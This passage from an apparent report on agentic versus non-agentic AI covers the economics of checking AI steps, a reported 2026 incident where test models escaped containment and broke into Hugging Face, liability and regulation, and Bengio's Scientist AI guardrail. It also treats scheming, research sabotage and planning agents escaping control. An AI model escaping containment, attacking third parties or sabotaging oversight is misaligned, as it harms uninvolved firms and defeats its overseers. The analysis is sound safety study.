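In a simplified version, a job has three steps, AI gets each one right 95% of the time, each check takes 10 minutes, and a failed check means redoing the work it covered. Checking every step takes an average of 3 × 10/0.95, or about 32 minutes, while checking only at the end takes 10/0.95³, or about 12 minutes. If AI gets each step right only half the time, checking every step takes 60 minutes and checking at the end takes 80. Checking every step therefore takes less time than a single final check when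 AI is unreliable, but more once AI is reliable enough.

In the model, a firm might also replace a person who is better than the AI. Suppose a worker can do the middle step perfectly in 5 minutes. Taken alone, that step should go to the worker, because having AI do it and checking the result would take more than 10 minutes. But a person in the middle breaks the chain of AI steps, so somebody also has to check the first step separately. The whole job then takes about 26 minutes instead of 12. Karnofsky's tool leaves each decision to a person, and by this reasoning a firm could abandon that arrangement even where its people make better decisions than the AI.

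Demirer and colleagues found patterns in real work that fit the model. Steps that AI carries out tend to occur next to each other, and AI is more likely to carry out a given step in jobs where it also does the neighbouring ones. These are correlations, and they could have other causes, such as software that makes a whole group of steps easy to automate. The model also implies that better AI may make little difference until it passes a threshold at which long chains become worthwhile, and that firms then reorganise all at once. A company that still reviews every step today may therefore suddenly stop doing so.

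The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy summarises related work by Horton and Shahidi, two of the paper's authors, as a recommendation to group tasks together, with human input at the start and the end. This describes an agent whose user sets the goal and checks the result. It is efficient if the final check catches the failures and the agent does nothing irreversible before then. Both conditions often hold when the agent is writing a report. If the task includes deleting files or paying suppliers, the final check may come too late, so the person should also approve those steps.

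Selective approval of this kind may slow work only slightly. Renee Gosline, also at the initiative, found that well-placed friction improved outcomes with little loss of efficiency. Michael Schrage's proposal, which is theoretical, is to hold certain decisions until a person has considered them and the reasoning behind them. Both approaches depend on someone knowing in advance which steps are dangerous.

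### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. The models escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that nobody at OpenAI had directed the attack or, for several days, knew about it. Hugging Face went to the police, then announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models were responsible.

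OpenAI first treated the intrusion mainly as a security failure. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* later attributed it to models that resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks, and said that a highly capable research model, used only inside the company, was mainly responsible. OpenAI called the intrusion the most severe activity of its kind that it had found from its models.

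This is much stronger evidence for Soares's argument about persistence than a program that cheats on its tests. The models kept pursuing a task past an obstacle that their developers had meant to stop them. OpenAI had tried to limit one of the three ingredients of dangerous agency, the models' affordances, while leaving their intelligence and goal-directedness in place, and the limit failed. The attack doesn't show that the models had a lasting aim of their own, since trying to solve the task they had been given is enough to explain it.

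In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, published that September, Bengio traces such behaviour to training. He argues that reinforcement learning produces a system that searches for the actions that maximise its rewards, and that larger models trained for longer will search better. He presents this as a hypothesis, but it leads to the testable prediction that such incidents will become more severe as capabilities grow unless developers change how they train models.

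Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, writes that the immediate damage was limited, but that similar behaviour in a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. Constantin (2026), in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*, reports that Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing and full records of what the models had done. OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July. TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive did not plan to sue.

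The break-in harmed a company that had not chosen to use the agent and had no say in the test. OpenAI certainly lost staff time and some reputation, but it could decline to cover the largest cost. No customer had deployed the model. A developer could sell only non-agentic advisers and still run agents like this one in its own laboratory, so persuading customers to choose non-agentic AI would not remove every dangerous agent.

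Bengio's post also refers to METR's investigation of the incident and to an analysis by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which found that loss-of-control incidents were getting worse. Incidents can become more common even if each agent is no more dangerous than before. If incidents doubled while the number of users grew fivefold, incidents per user would fall by 60%. That rate matters to a firm deciding whether to buy an agent. The total number of incidents and the severity of the worst one can both rise even as each buyer's risk falls, and they matter more to everyone else.

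### Whether failures slowed adoption

In August, Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI*, reported that OpenAI itself had called the incident a warning shot to the world. Yet the industry did not initially retreat from agents. Within a week of OpenAI's disclosure, dozens of companies led by Nvidia had formed an alliance to build open-source AI tools for cyber-defence, and many of them had signed a letter urging the US government not to ban models with downloadable weights. Perrigo describes the alliance and the letter as part of an argument over who should have powerful models. If defenders respond to dangerous agents by using more AI, an incident can even increase demand for it.

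The usage data doesn't establish whether ordinary customers became more cautious after the incident. Johnston and colleagues' figures end in June, before it happened. Anthropic's internal figures continue until August and show heavy use of agents, but an AI company's staff are probably among the people least likely to stop using them. In November, Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) described 66 interviews about 58 companies' use of Claude, but the sample didn't include companies that had given up on it. The companies reported few layoffs but less hiring, and said that their most valuable uses often involved reorganising jobs around AI.

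Nothing here suggests that users abandoned agents. That is to be expected if users rarely bear the harm from the worst failures. A lawyer whose agent drafts contracts well learns nothing from the Hugging Face incident about how likely that agent is to misread a clause. Failures that harm the buyer directly, such as a deleted database, should discourage use more, but firms can often respond by restricting what an agent can access.

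### Liability, law and slow organisations

Liability could make owners pay for more of the harm their AI systems cause. It applies to tools as well as agents. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot answered a question about a discount incorrectly. But a system that acts can cause harm without anyone relying on its advice, so strict liability should usually add more to the cost of an agent than to the cost of a tool.

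The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers liable for defective software, including AI, without proof that they were negligent. Only individuals can claim compensation under it, for injuries, damaged property and certain losses of data, so a company in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on other law.

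Insurance can replace an uncertain future loss with a yearly premium. A firm that underestimates the danger of its agent may notice a high premium, and a discount for requiring human approval of risky steps would give it a reason to keep people involved. If the law made insurance compulsory, these incentives would also apply to firms too poor to pay for the damage themselves. But insurers can only charge for harm that someone is liable for, and they have few past cases from which to estimate the chance of a very rare disaster.

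The EU's AI Act requires human oversight more directly. Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively, including many used in hiring and credit decisions. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard its output and stop it, and must remain aware of their own tendency to trust it too much. This duty was originally due to apply to those uses from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it until December 2027 at the latest.

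The Act doesn't require a person to approve each result, except in some cases of biometric identification, where two people must confirm a match. A firm could use a goal-directed agent and still comply if a competent employee monitored it and could switch it off. The duty therefore favours supervised agents over unsupervised ones, and gives a non-agentic design an advantage only if it is easier to understand or cheaper to oversee. The duty also can't guarantee that oversight works, because an employee who can stop a system but has to watch 20 copies of it may not notice a problem in time.

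The slow pace of human and organisational change is a less deliberate restraint. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that it will limit AI's effects on society more than AI's capabilities will. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and call advanced AI transformative. In medicine, for example, AI may find drugs faster, but clinical trials will still take years unless regulators and companies find better ways to run them. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones. In their tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading agents wrote.

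The usage data support them in part. OpenAI's staff and its clients had access to the same models, yet nearly all of the staff used Codex and only 17% of the clients' users did. Johnston and colleagues conclude that adoption depends on access to files, management, skills and ways of reviewing the work. In Anthropic's measurements of Claude Code, the longest turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, and they grew smoothly, without jumping when new models came out. This suggests that people were giving agents less freedom than the agents could already use.

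However, "slow" is relative when the number of users can grow fivefold in five months. Kapoor and colleagues also don't want to keep every obstacle in place, and they criticise resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. Their view still gives a reason to expect a delay between agents becoming more capable and most organisations relying on them. During that delay, a non-agentic product can compete by fitting into existing work, because a firm whose staff already make the decisions can give them better advice without redesigning any jobs. Once a firm has reorganised around agents, hired fewer junior staff and stopped training people to do the intermediate steps, it would have to reorganise again to use the same product.

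## 2025 to 2026: Bengio's Scientist AI and its answer to the competition problem

A firm that has reorganised its work around agents has little use for a system that only answers questions. This is a problem for Scientist AI, the most developed non-agentic design. In February 2025 the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed it mainly as an alternative to general agents. By April 2026 Bengio was also planning an agent built on top of it.

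### The proposal and LawZero

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed a system with two parts. One generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. If two diagnoses explain a patient's symptoms about equally well, for example, the system should give weight to both instead of picking one. They proposed three uses for it: helping human scientists, checking the actions that agents propose, and helping researchers build superintelligent AI more safely.

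Bengio and colleagues also argued that extra computing power would make Scientist AI safer, because its training objective has a single best solution and more computing power should bring the system closer to it. They contrasted this with evidence that current models become more prone to deception as developers train them with more computing power.

In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build the system. LawZero (2025) announced a grant from the Gates Foundation that August. By the time of the grant, it had raised more than US$35 million, up from US$30 million at launch, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) lists LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation, and in September LawZero (2026)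 announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million.

*Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) reports that the money will help pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing in Canada. LawZero says it is a nonprofit to keep market and government pressure from compromising safety. It therefore doesn't have to outsell agents to survive, but its design can reduce the danger from agents only if other people use it.

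### Separating claims from facts

A language model that learns to continue text learns what people would write, whether or not it is true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which Bengio and 15 co-authors published in July 2026, proposes to change this by having developers record most training text as claims that somebody made, with the source and date attached. A page from a Flat Earth website would become a record that the Flat Earth Society made a certain statement in 2025, which is true even though the statement is false. Only direct measurements, program outputs, and proven statements would count as facts.

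*AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that says its product is safe. This is weak evidence if the company would probably say so anyway. Suppose the predictor starts with a probability of 0.7 that the product is safe. It estimates that the company would call the product safe 99% of the time if it were safe and 90% of the time if it were not. By Bayes' rule, the company's statement raises the probability only slightly, to

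0.7 × 0.99 / (0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.90) ≈ 0.72.

An independent laboratory then reports that the product is safe. If the laboratory would report this for 95% of safe products and 10% of unsafe ones, the probability that the product is safe rises to about 0.96. A language model continuing the company's press release would write "safe" in either case.

The predictor's target is the full set of probabilities that follow in this way from a neutral starting point and all the records. A second network, the Explainer, helps by suggesting statements that could account for each record. For a record of a claim, the suggestions must include the claim itself, here "the product is safe", and the predictor must estimate how likely it is to be true. Users can later use the same words to ask whether the product is safe. They can also ask what the company would say, and the two answers can differ.

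All this assumes that the predictor learns to treat "the product is safe" as a statement about the product rather than about what people tend to say. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* argues that the fact itself is the simpler explanation because it can account for many records, such as measurements, complaints and translations of the same report. That is plausible for questions that people have measured and argued about, but less certain where nearly every source repeats the same mistake, because "everyone believes this" would then explain the records just as well. The paper recommends testing the assumption in any real system, and concedes that a network might contain knowledge it cannot express in sentences.

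### Rewarding accuracy but never effects

Under *consequence-invariant training*, developers never reward, penalise or select a predictor because of what happens when people use its predictions. For example, a traffic forecaster may learn from records of past jams, and may even predict how drivers will respond to a forecast. But its developers must not reward a forecast for clearing the motorway, or try out several versions and keep the one that produces the best traffic.

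Ordinary training on existing text already meets much of this requirement, but training on people's ratings does not, because it rewards answers for how readers react. All of Scientist AI's training would meet the requirement. If a forecast changed the traffic, developers could record this and include it in the data for a later training run, like any other observation.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* also defines the property formally, in terms of symmetry. Suppose a marker steps left or right along a line, and the predictor's forecasts influence which way it goes. If left and right are equivalent in everything known beforehand, the predictor's influence at position −3 must mirror its influence at position 3. A predictor that steered the marker towards 5 would break this symmetry, because it would push right from both positions. But a predictor that steered it towards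 0 would satisfy the definition, because it would push left from 3 and right from −3. The definition therefore excludes many hidden goals, but not all.

Even an honest forecast can change what it predicts. Suppose the chance of a jam on a motorway is 0.5 if nobody publishes a forecast, and publishing a forecast of q lowers it to 0.5 − 0.5q because drivers stay away. A published forecast of 0.5 would be wrong, since the chance would fall to 0.25. The forecast that is still correct after publication satisfies q = 0.5 − 0.5q, so q = 1/3.

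Some questions have several such answers. A forecast of a bank's chance of failing might be correct at either 2% or 95%, because the higher figure would start a run on the bank. In this design, ordinary program code chooses between the accurate forecasts using explicit criteria that people can audit, such as preferring the one with less predicted harm.

### The scaffold and the guardrail

That code is the scaffold, which also supplies any agency the system needs. *AI Safety* describes a scaffold that receives a goal, makes a plan and proposes actions, such as installing a software patch. Before any consequential action, the predictor acts as a guardrail by estimating the action's benefits, harms and uncertainty. It could also check an agent that another company had trained in the usual way, so customers could keep the agents they already use.

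*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* gives a rule for when to block an output. Let p₁ be the predicted probability of a specified harm if the system releases the output, and p₀ the probability if it withholds the output. The guardrail blocks the output when

ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀/(1 − p₀)) ≥ α,

where the developers choose α. The left side is the increase in the logarithm of the odds. With α = 0.5, the guardrail blocks anything that multiplies the odds of harm by about 1.65 or more. It would block an output that raised the risk from 0.1% to 0.2%, because that doubles the odds. It would release one that raised the risk from 10% to 14%, which multiplies the odds by only 1.47, although this adds 40 times as much risk. Developers would therefore need a smaller α for harms that are already common.

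Small risks can also accumulate. If 100 outputs each add 0.05 to the logarithm of the odds, each one passes, but together they add 5, which multiplies the odds by about 148 and raises a risk of 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 675. The paper assumes in its safety argument that a guardrail using ideal probabilities would keep the total risk within a set limit, and acknowledges that developers would have to check or assume this for each deployment.

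The guardrail matters to the argument from competition mainly because it can replace the human reviewer at most steps. Under Gwern's bottleneck formula, waiting for a person limits how fast any process can go, whereas a predictor works at machine speed. But every check requires two estimates of harm. If each estimate takes a tenth of the compute the agent uses to choose a step, checking every step adds 20%, twice the alignment tax that Leike thought might already be prohibitive. Checking one step in ten adds only 2%, but requires a way to identify the dangerous steps first.

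False alarms could be a bigger burden than the checks themselves. If the guardrail wrongly blocks 1% of harmless steps, only about 5% of 300-step tasks would finish uninterrupted (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The agent could sometimes find another way to continue, but if a person had to resolve each interruption, the agent would again spend some of its time waiting for people.

### The chance of a dangerous predictor

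A guardrail gives little protection if its own predictor consistently underestimates harm. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* therefore tries to limit the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the odds of a specified harm above a set limit even with the guardrail in place. Its central theorem states that at every stage of training,

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

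R_shell measures how common dangerous predictors are before training. Networks start with random settings, and each possible setting gives a different predictor. These predictors can be grouped into bands by their training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the ideal probabilities. R_shell is the highest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous fraction within any band.

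If R_shell is one in a billion and C_bad is 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If C_bad is a billion, the limit is 1, which is no protection. The proof takes only a few lines. After training, the dangerous fraction of every band is at most C_bad × R_shell, so the average over all the bands can't be higher. Showing that the two factors are small is harder, and the paper gives arguments for this but no proof.

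The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In the paper's example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to approve 100 harmful replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the 10,000 errors were independent, the fraction that made all of them would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper presents this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But assuming independence is misleading here, because one mistaken belief could cause all 10,000 errors. If one predictor in a thousand in some band treated a certain kind of flattery as harmless, and such flattery was enough to cause the harm, R_shell would be at least 0.001.

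The argument for a small C_bad relies on consequence-invariant training. Because this training never rewards a predictor for its effects, it doesn't directly favour dangerous predictors. It could still favour them by accident, for instance if a feature that helped a network learn quickly also made it dangerous. The theorem assumes that this accidental bias is limited.

Researchers could refute the claim that R_shell is small by finding many dangerous predictors with similar losses. Confirming it would be much harder, since nobody can compute either factor directly. Random settings almost never produce a predictor as accurate as a trained one, so researchers would learn little about the bands that matter most by sampling them.

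The paper also has a simpler result that does not depend on the assumption about C_bad. With enough computing power, the predictor should approach the ideal probabilities, so if a guardrail using those probabilities would be safe, the trained system becomes safe too. However, this result applies only in the limit, and real developers have to stop training at some point.

Both results concern hidden goals inside the predictor. They do not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data, people who misuse an honest predictor, or agents that developers build around it. They also measure danger by the ideal probabilities, so they leave out hazards that the data don't reveal.

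### What the design gives up

In an appendix, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* considers the objection that a competitive AI has to be active because it must run experiments, gather information and adapt. The paper answers that the scaffold can do these things by searching the web, querying a database or running a simulation, then giving the predictor the results as information about the current question. For instance, if the question is whether a bridge design will hold, the scaffold could simulate a storm and the predictor could revise its estimate. The predictor could also learn from records of past tool use.

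This works well for the part of agents' advantage that comes from tools, such as their extra points on Humanity's Last Exam, because a scaffold could give a predictor much the same tools.

However, according to the appendix, the guarantee would not cover a predictor trained on the results of its own actions. Agents' largest gains on long tasks seem to have come from that kind of training. Deep Research, for example, did far better on BrowseComp than GPT-4o with a browser.

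The design can keep some of this. It treats proven statements and the outputs of programs as facts, so a predictor can learn from correct proofs and test results without acquiring a preference about the world. It also allows a separate component to learn which tools to call, if developers define success as better predictions. That component could learn to keep searching for an answer, much as Deep Research does, but developers could not train it to run a shop by rewarding it for profits.

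A developer who needs that skill could train a separate agent in the usual way and use Scientist AI only as its guardrail. This keeps most of the agent's capability, but safety then depends on Scientist AI recognising harm in plans from an agent that may be better than it at the task.

Commercial pressure could also undermine the guarantee after training. Consequence-invariant training rules out testing versions of a predictor on users and keeping whichever increases usage, as Gwern suspected Google of doing with Maps. A company selling Scientist AI would have to give up this common method of improving its product, and could break the rule without changing the training code.

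### An agent built from predictions

Bengio accepts much of the argument about demand. In April 2026 he told Robert Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that "what the world is demanding and building are these agents that have goals". He said he had focused on safe oracles and could have communicated his plan better. Under that plan, LawZero would start with a guardrail for existing agents and then design an agentic Scientist AI, for which Bengio expects similar guarantees.

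This agent would choose actions by asking the predictor about them. For each possible action, it would ask how likely the action was to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. Suppose a company wants to free up space on a server, and the chances of success and of harm are independent:

| Action | Chance of freeing enough space | Chance of serious harm | Chance of success without harm |
|---|---|---|---|
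| Delete all old files | 99% | 5% | 94% |
| Compress old files | 90% | 0.1% | 90% |
| Ask staff to tidy up | 30% | 0% | 30% |

If the agent takes the action with the highest figure in the last column, it deletes the files, despite a 5% chance of destroying something important. If the risk of harm is also limited to 1%, it compresses them instead. The guardrail could provide such a limit, but someone would have to decide how much harm is acceptable and describe the harm well enough for the predictor to recognise it.

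The plan resembles Karnofsky's 2011 sketch but adds a check for harm and then carries out the action. Most of the difficulty is again in making the predictions.

Searching through many actions makes errors in those predictions more dangerous. Suppose an agent considers 10,000 plans, of which 100 are dangerous, and the guardrail misses 1% of the dangerous ones. On average, one dangerous plan gets through. If that plan reaches the goal fastest because it skips precautions, the agent may rank it first, even if the predictor is honest and its errors are unrelated. The safety theorem does not cover this case.

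*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* leaves the design of an agent to future work. Bengio told Wiblin that building the agent would involve modifying how the predictor is trained, and that similar mathematics could show the agent to be safe. The agent's ability to compete depends heavily on whether the modified training can use feedback from the agent's own actions, which the existing guarantee does not cover. In September 2026, *AI Safety* still described the earlier arrangement, in which the scaffold supplies the agency and a non-agentic predictor checks it.

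### Experiments, capability and time

Observation often can't show what causes what. Suppose people who take a certain vitamin have fewer heart attacks. The vitamin may protect them, or people who take vitamins may also exercise more. If both explanations fit the records equally well, more records of the same kind won't show which is right, but a trial that assigns the vitamin at random could. A system that runs experiments may therefore learn things that a passive predictor cannot.

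Bengio and colleagues replied in 2025 that probabilities are enough to design experiments, so scientific discovery does not require agents trained by reinforcement learning. In the vitamin example, suppose each explanation has a probability of 0.5. A trial would show a benefit 90% of the time if the vitamin works and 10% of the time if it doesn't, compared with 60% and 40% for a survey. The trial would provide about 0.53 bits of information on average and the survey about 0.03, where one bit would settle the question. A predictor that supplies these four percentages gives scientists most of what they need to choose the trial, which they can then approve and run.

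This is a good answer for science, where each experiment is slow and worth some thought. The training data would also include the results of many past experiments. Even the active learning that Gwern described remains possible, because a scaffold can choose each test based on the result of the last. The answer is weaker for skills that take thousands of quick attempts to learn, such as repairing large programs. The predictor can use the result of one attempt to answer the next question, but it can't be trained on that result until a later training run.

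It is harder to judge whether the predictor would be as capable as an ordinary language model. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* argues that the predictor's training data would contain everything a language model learns from, plus labels that separate claims from facts. In principle, the predictor could therefore recover a language model's next-word predictions with the same architecture, data and computing power. Bengio thinks it might even be more capable, because it is trained to understand what is true.

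Wiblin doubted this, since AI companies would presumably invest more in the method if it were better. Bengio answered that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that competition keeps the companies focused on small improvements to their current methods. Wiblin suggested that a company far behind its rivals might have more reason to bet on a different approach, which Bengio found plausible. If they are right, competition is delaying a design that could compete. But the companies would also show little interest if the design were worse than their current methods.

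Scientist AI also lacks the cost advantage that Hubinger and colleagues expected predictors to have, because its predictor would not start from an existing language model. Researchers could still fine-tune an existing model on the new kind of data to get early evidence. Wiblin reports that training a frontier-scale version from scratch would cost billions of dollars, which is far more than the full C$300 million.

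Critics therefore worry that Scientist AI will arrive too late to matter. When Wiblin raised this, Bengio replied that he saw no better path, and that with so much at stake it would be foolish to rely only on patching current systems. He did not promise that Scientist AI would be ready in time, but said that more computing and engineers would speed up the work, as he hoped to do over the next year or two. He also asked companies not to design the next generation of AI with systems they cannot trust. If they agreed, slower approaches might have more time to catch up.

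This is a stronger argument for funding the research than for expecting it to succeed. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* reports no experiments and does not test its claim about capability. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, with the system first used as a guardrail. So LawZero has not yet shown how a trained Scientist AI compares with frontier systems. A useful test of the guardrail would run the same agent with and without it, and measure how many tasks the agent finishes, what they cost and how many harmful actions get through.

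## 2023 to 2026: non-agentic AI as a temporary measure

A system like Scientist AI that is ready in time and works as intended may be worth building even if agents far surpass it five years later, provided people use those five years well. Karnofsky suggested in 2012 that people could use tools to design a safe agent, and in 2023 Hubinger and colleagues hoped that predictors could do similar work until stronger systems overtook them. Both were proposing a *stop-gap*, a temporary measure to use while people look for a lasting solution.

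Non-agentic AI could serve as a stopgap in two ways. It could speed up alignment research, helping people learn sooner how to build safe agents. It could also supply most of the benefits of AI while governments restrict agents, which would make the restrictions easier to accept. In the second case, non-agentic AI would not have to outcompete agents, because the law would keep the most dangerous ones off the market.

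### How much alignment research needs agents

Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) argues that if AI speeds up capabilities research while alignment research still depends on slow and scarce humans, the humans will probably not finish in time. He therefore wants AI that can safely do all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Following Leike, he calls this an *alignment MVP*, from the business term "minimum viable product". Building one should be no harder than building a safe superintelligence, because a safe superintelligence would itself qualify.

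The main danger is that the AI schemes, for instance by sabotaging the research or withholding its best work to gain power. According to Carlsmith, an AI can scheme only if it makes plans, understands its own situation and has long-term goals for the world. He doubts that alignment research needs all three. Although the field has a distant aim, a system could contribute to it through tasks that take only a few hours. A system that studies the inside of a neural network may also not need to know much about the world around it.

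For example, a researcher could give a non-agentic system 1,000 sentences that activate one part of a network and ask it what they have in common. The researcher could then test the answer on new sentences. The system can answer without having a preference about what happens to the network.

Carlsmith has met people who believe that any AI capable of doing science at the level of top humans would scheme by default. He replies that this view implies strong predictions about which discoveries are possible without schemers. AlphaFold is evidence against the view, but only weakly, because it predicts the shapes of molecules and does not do a biologist's whole job. He concludes that "maybe some kinds of alignment research can be done using non-agentic AIs".

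The most promising kinds of research are those whose results people can check. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about research that people can test with experiments or mathematics. He is less optimistic about conceptual research, such as judging a threat that nobody can yet test for, because people can only assess it by thinking and arguing. But he expects the testable research to help with the conceptual research. In one experiment he suggests, developers would leave recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data. Physicists who don't know string theory would then try to reproduce those results with the AI's help. If they succeeded, similar methods might let people judge other work beyond their expertise. A system that only answers questions would be enough for this.

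Avoiding agents would not remove every danger. In May 2026 Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, criticised the leading plan for automating alignment research, in which agents do more of the work with each generation and take over the main responsibility once they outperform humans at every relevant task. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could produce convincing but disastrously wrong safety assessments even if no agent schemes, because much of the research consists of vague tasks that are hard to supervise. An honest predictor could make the same kind of mistake. For example, it might give a flawed safety argument a probability of 0.95 because all the experts in its data overlooked the flaw. People would still have to check the hardest parts, which limits how much AI can speed up the research.

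### Benefits without the most dangerous agents

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues proposed the most direct restriction in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024), a *Science* article about long-term planning agents (LTPAs). Their co-authors include Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The article argues that LTPAs have an incentive to deceive people and escape their control, and that tests of sufficiently capable LTPAs are unlikely to reveal this. A summary from CHAI, the lead author's research centre, also titled *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), explains that testers would have to find out whether a system would escape human control if it could, without giving it a chance to do so.

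The article's main proposal is that "Developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable LTPAs". Governments would also strictly control the resources needed to build them. A protein predictor would remain legal however capable it became, because it does not plan. Weak agents would also be allowed, so regulators would have to decide what level of capability to prohibit, and they couldn't rely on tests of the dangerous behaviour itself.

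The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposed a broader set of rules in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He argues that the most dangerous systems combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, while a very capable general system that only answers questions lacks autonomy. He would make developers of systems with all three strictly liable, so they would have to pay for any harm even if nobody could prove they were at fault. Executives could in some cases face criminal charges. A developer could avoid strict liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow or passive, or that people could reliably control it.

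Strict liability could reverse the firm's choice in the simple model of competition from 2018 to 2021. In that model, the firm chose an agent worth an extra 30 because it would pay for only 10 of the agent's expected damage of 100. If it had to pay for all 100, it would choose the passive system. Aguirre expects lawsuits to take years and mostly end in fines too small to matter to these companies, so he also wants executives to be personally liable.

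He would also cap the computing that goes into any AI output, whether from a tool or an agent, at 10²⁷ operations in total and 10²⁰ per second to begin with. He thinks passive systems can be harmful too, and that an expert system for virology, for example, should probably face stricter rules even if it is narrow and passive.

*Engineering the future*, the chapter on tools in Aguirre's essay *Keep The Future Human*, argues that people could get almost everything they want from AI without autonomous general systems. For instance, biologists with powerful tools could speed up medicine without a data centre full of artificial biologists. The success of AlphaFold and GenCast supports this argument for fields with plenty of data. The argument is less convincing for software, where agents save most of the labour by running the programs themselves.

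Aguirre concedes that cures would take longer and calls this "a real cost". He argues that waiting is still better, because almost everyone can enjoy the benefits later, whereas a catastrophe could be permanent. But some people will die while they wait. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

Suppose, for illustration, that a five-year ban on agents delays treatments that would save a million lives a year, so that five million people die who would otherwise have lived. If a catastrophe would kall all eight billion people now alive, the ban saves lives on average if it reduces the chance of catastrophe by more than 5 million/8 billion, or about 1 in 1,600. Better non-agentic tools would save some of the five million, so their quality affects whether a ban is worth having.

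### The proposals of 2026

By 2026 the debate had shifted towards AI that speeds up AI research. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the world to have the option of slowing down, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The statement does not mention agents separately.

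In September Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on companies to improve their models more slowly, so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole.

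The speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could extend. During this time, a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of later ones. The rule depends on what the model is used for, so a company would also have to wait before using a non-agentic model to design better training methods. As Amodei words it, though, the company could still use the new model for alignment research.

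Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that AI companies should be liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care. Unlike Aguirre's strict liability, this would give passive systems no special advantage. Mowshowitz also reports that Amodei supports three bills in Congress (Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security) as part of his answer to the worry that China will catch up. The bills target a rival country, and cutting off its access to advanced chips would leave it with fewer for tools as well as for agents.

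| Proposal | Main restriction | Treats agents differently? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on long-term planning agents (2024) | Nobody may build sufficiently capable ones | Yes |
| Strict liability (2025) | Developers pay for all harm from autonomous, general, highly capable systems | Yes |
| Caps on computing (2025) | Limits on total operations and speed | No |
| Employees' letter (July 2026) | None yet; asks for the means to slow automated AI development | No |
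| Waiting period (November 2026) | New models may not improve later ones for 60 to 90 days | No |

Only the first two would do much to reduce non-agentic AI's competitive disadvantage. Under Amodei's plan, a customer could still buy an agent. The newer proposals therefore do more for the first kind of stop-gap, AI that helps with alignment research, than for the second.

### How long the restraint has to last

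Suppose alignment research would take a time T without help from AI, and non-agentic AI makes it k times as fast. If governments or companies hold back dangerous agents for a time R, the research is finished before the restraint ends only if

T/k < R.

If T is 10 years and k is 2, the research takes five years, so a restraint would have to last at least that long. These values are illustrative, because nobody has measured T or k. Carlsmith also considers it possible that no amount of research at the level of top human experts would be enough, in which case no temporary measure would work.

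Suppose the restraint lasts only as long as Amodei's waiting period. To fit ten years (3,650 days) of research into a 90-day wait, non-agentic AI would have to make the research about 41 times as fast (k = 3,650/90). For a 60-day wait, k would have to be about 61.

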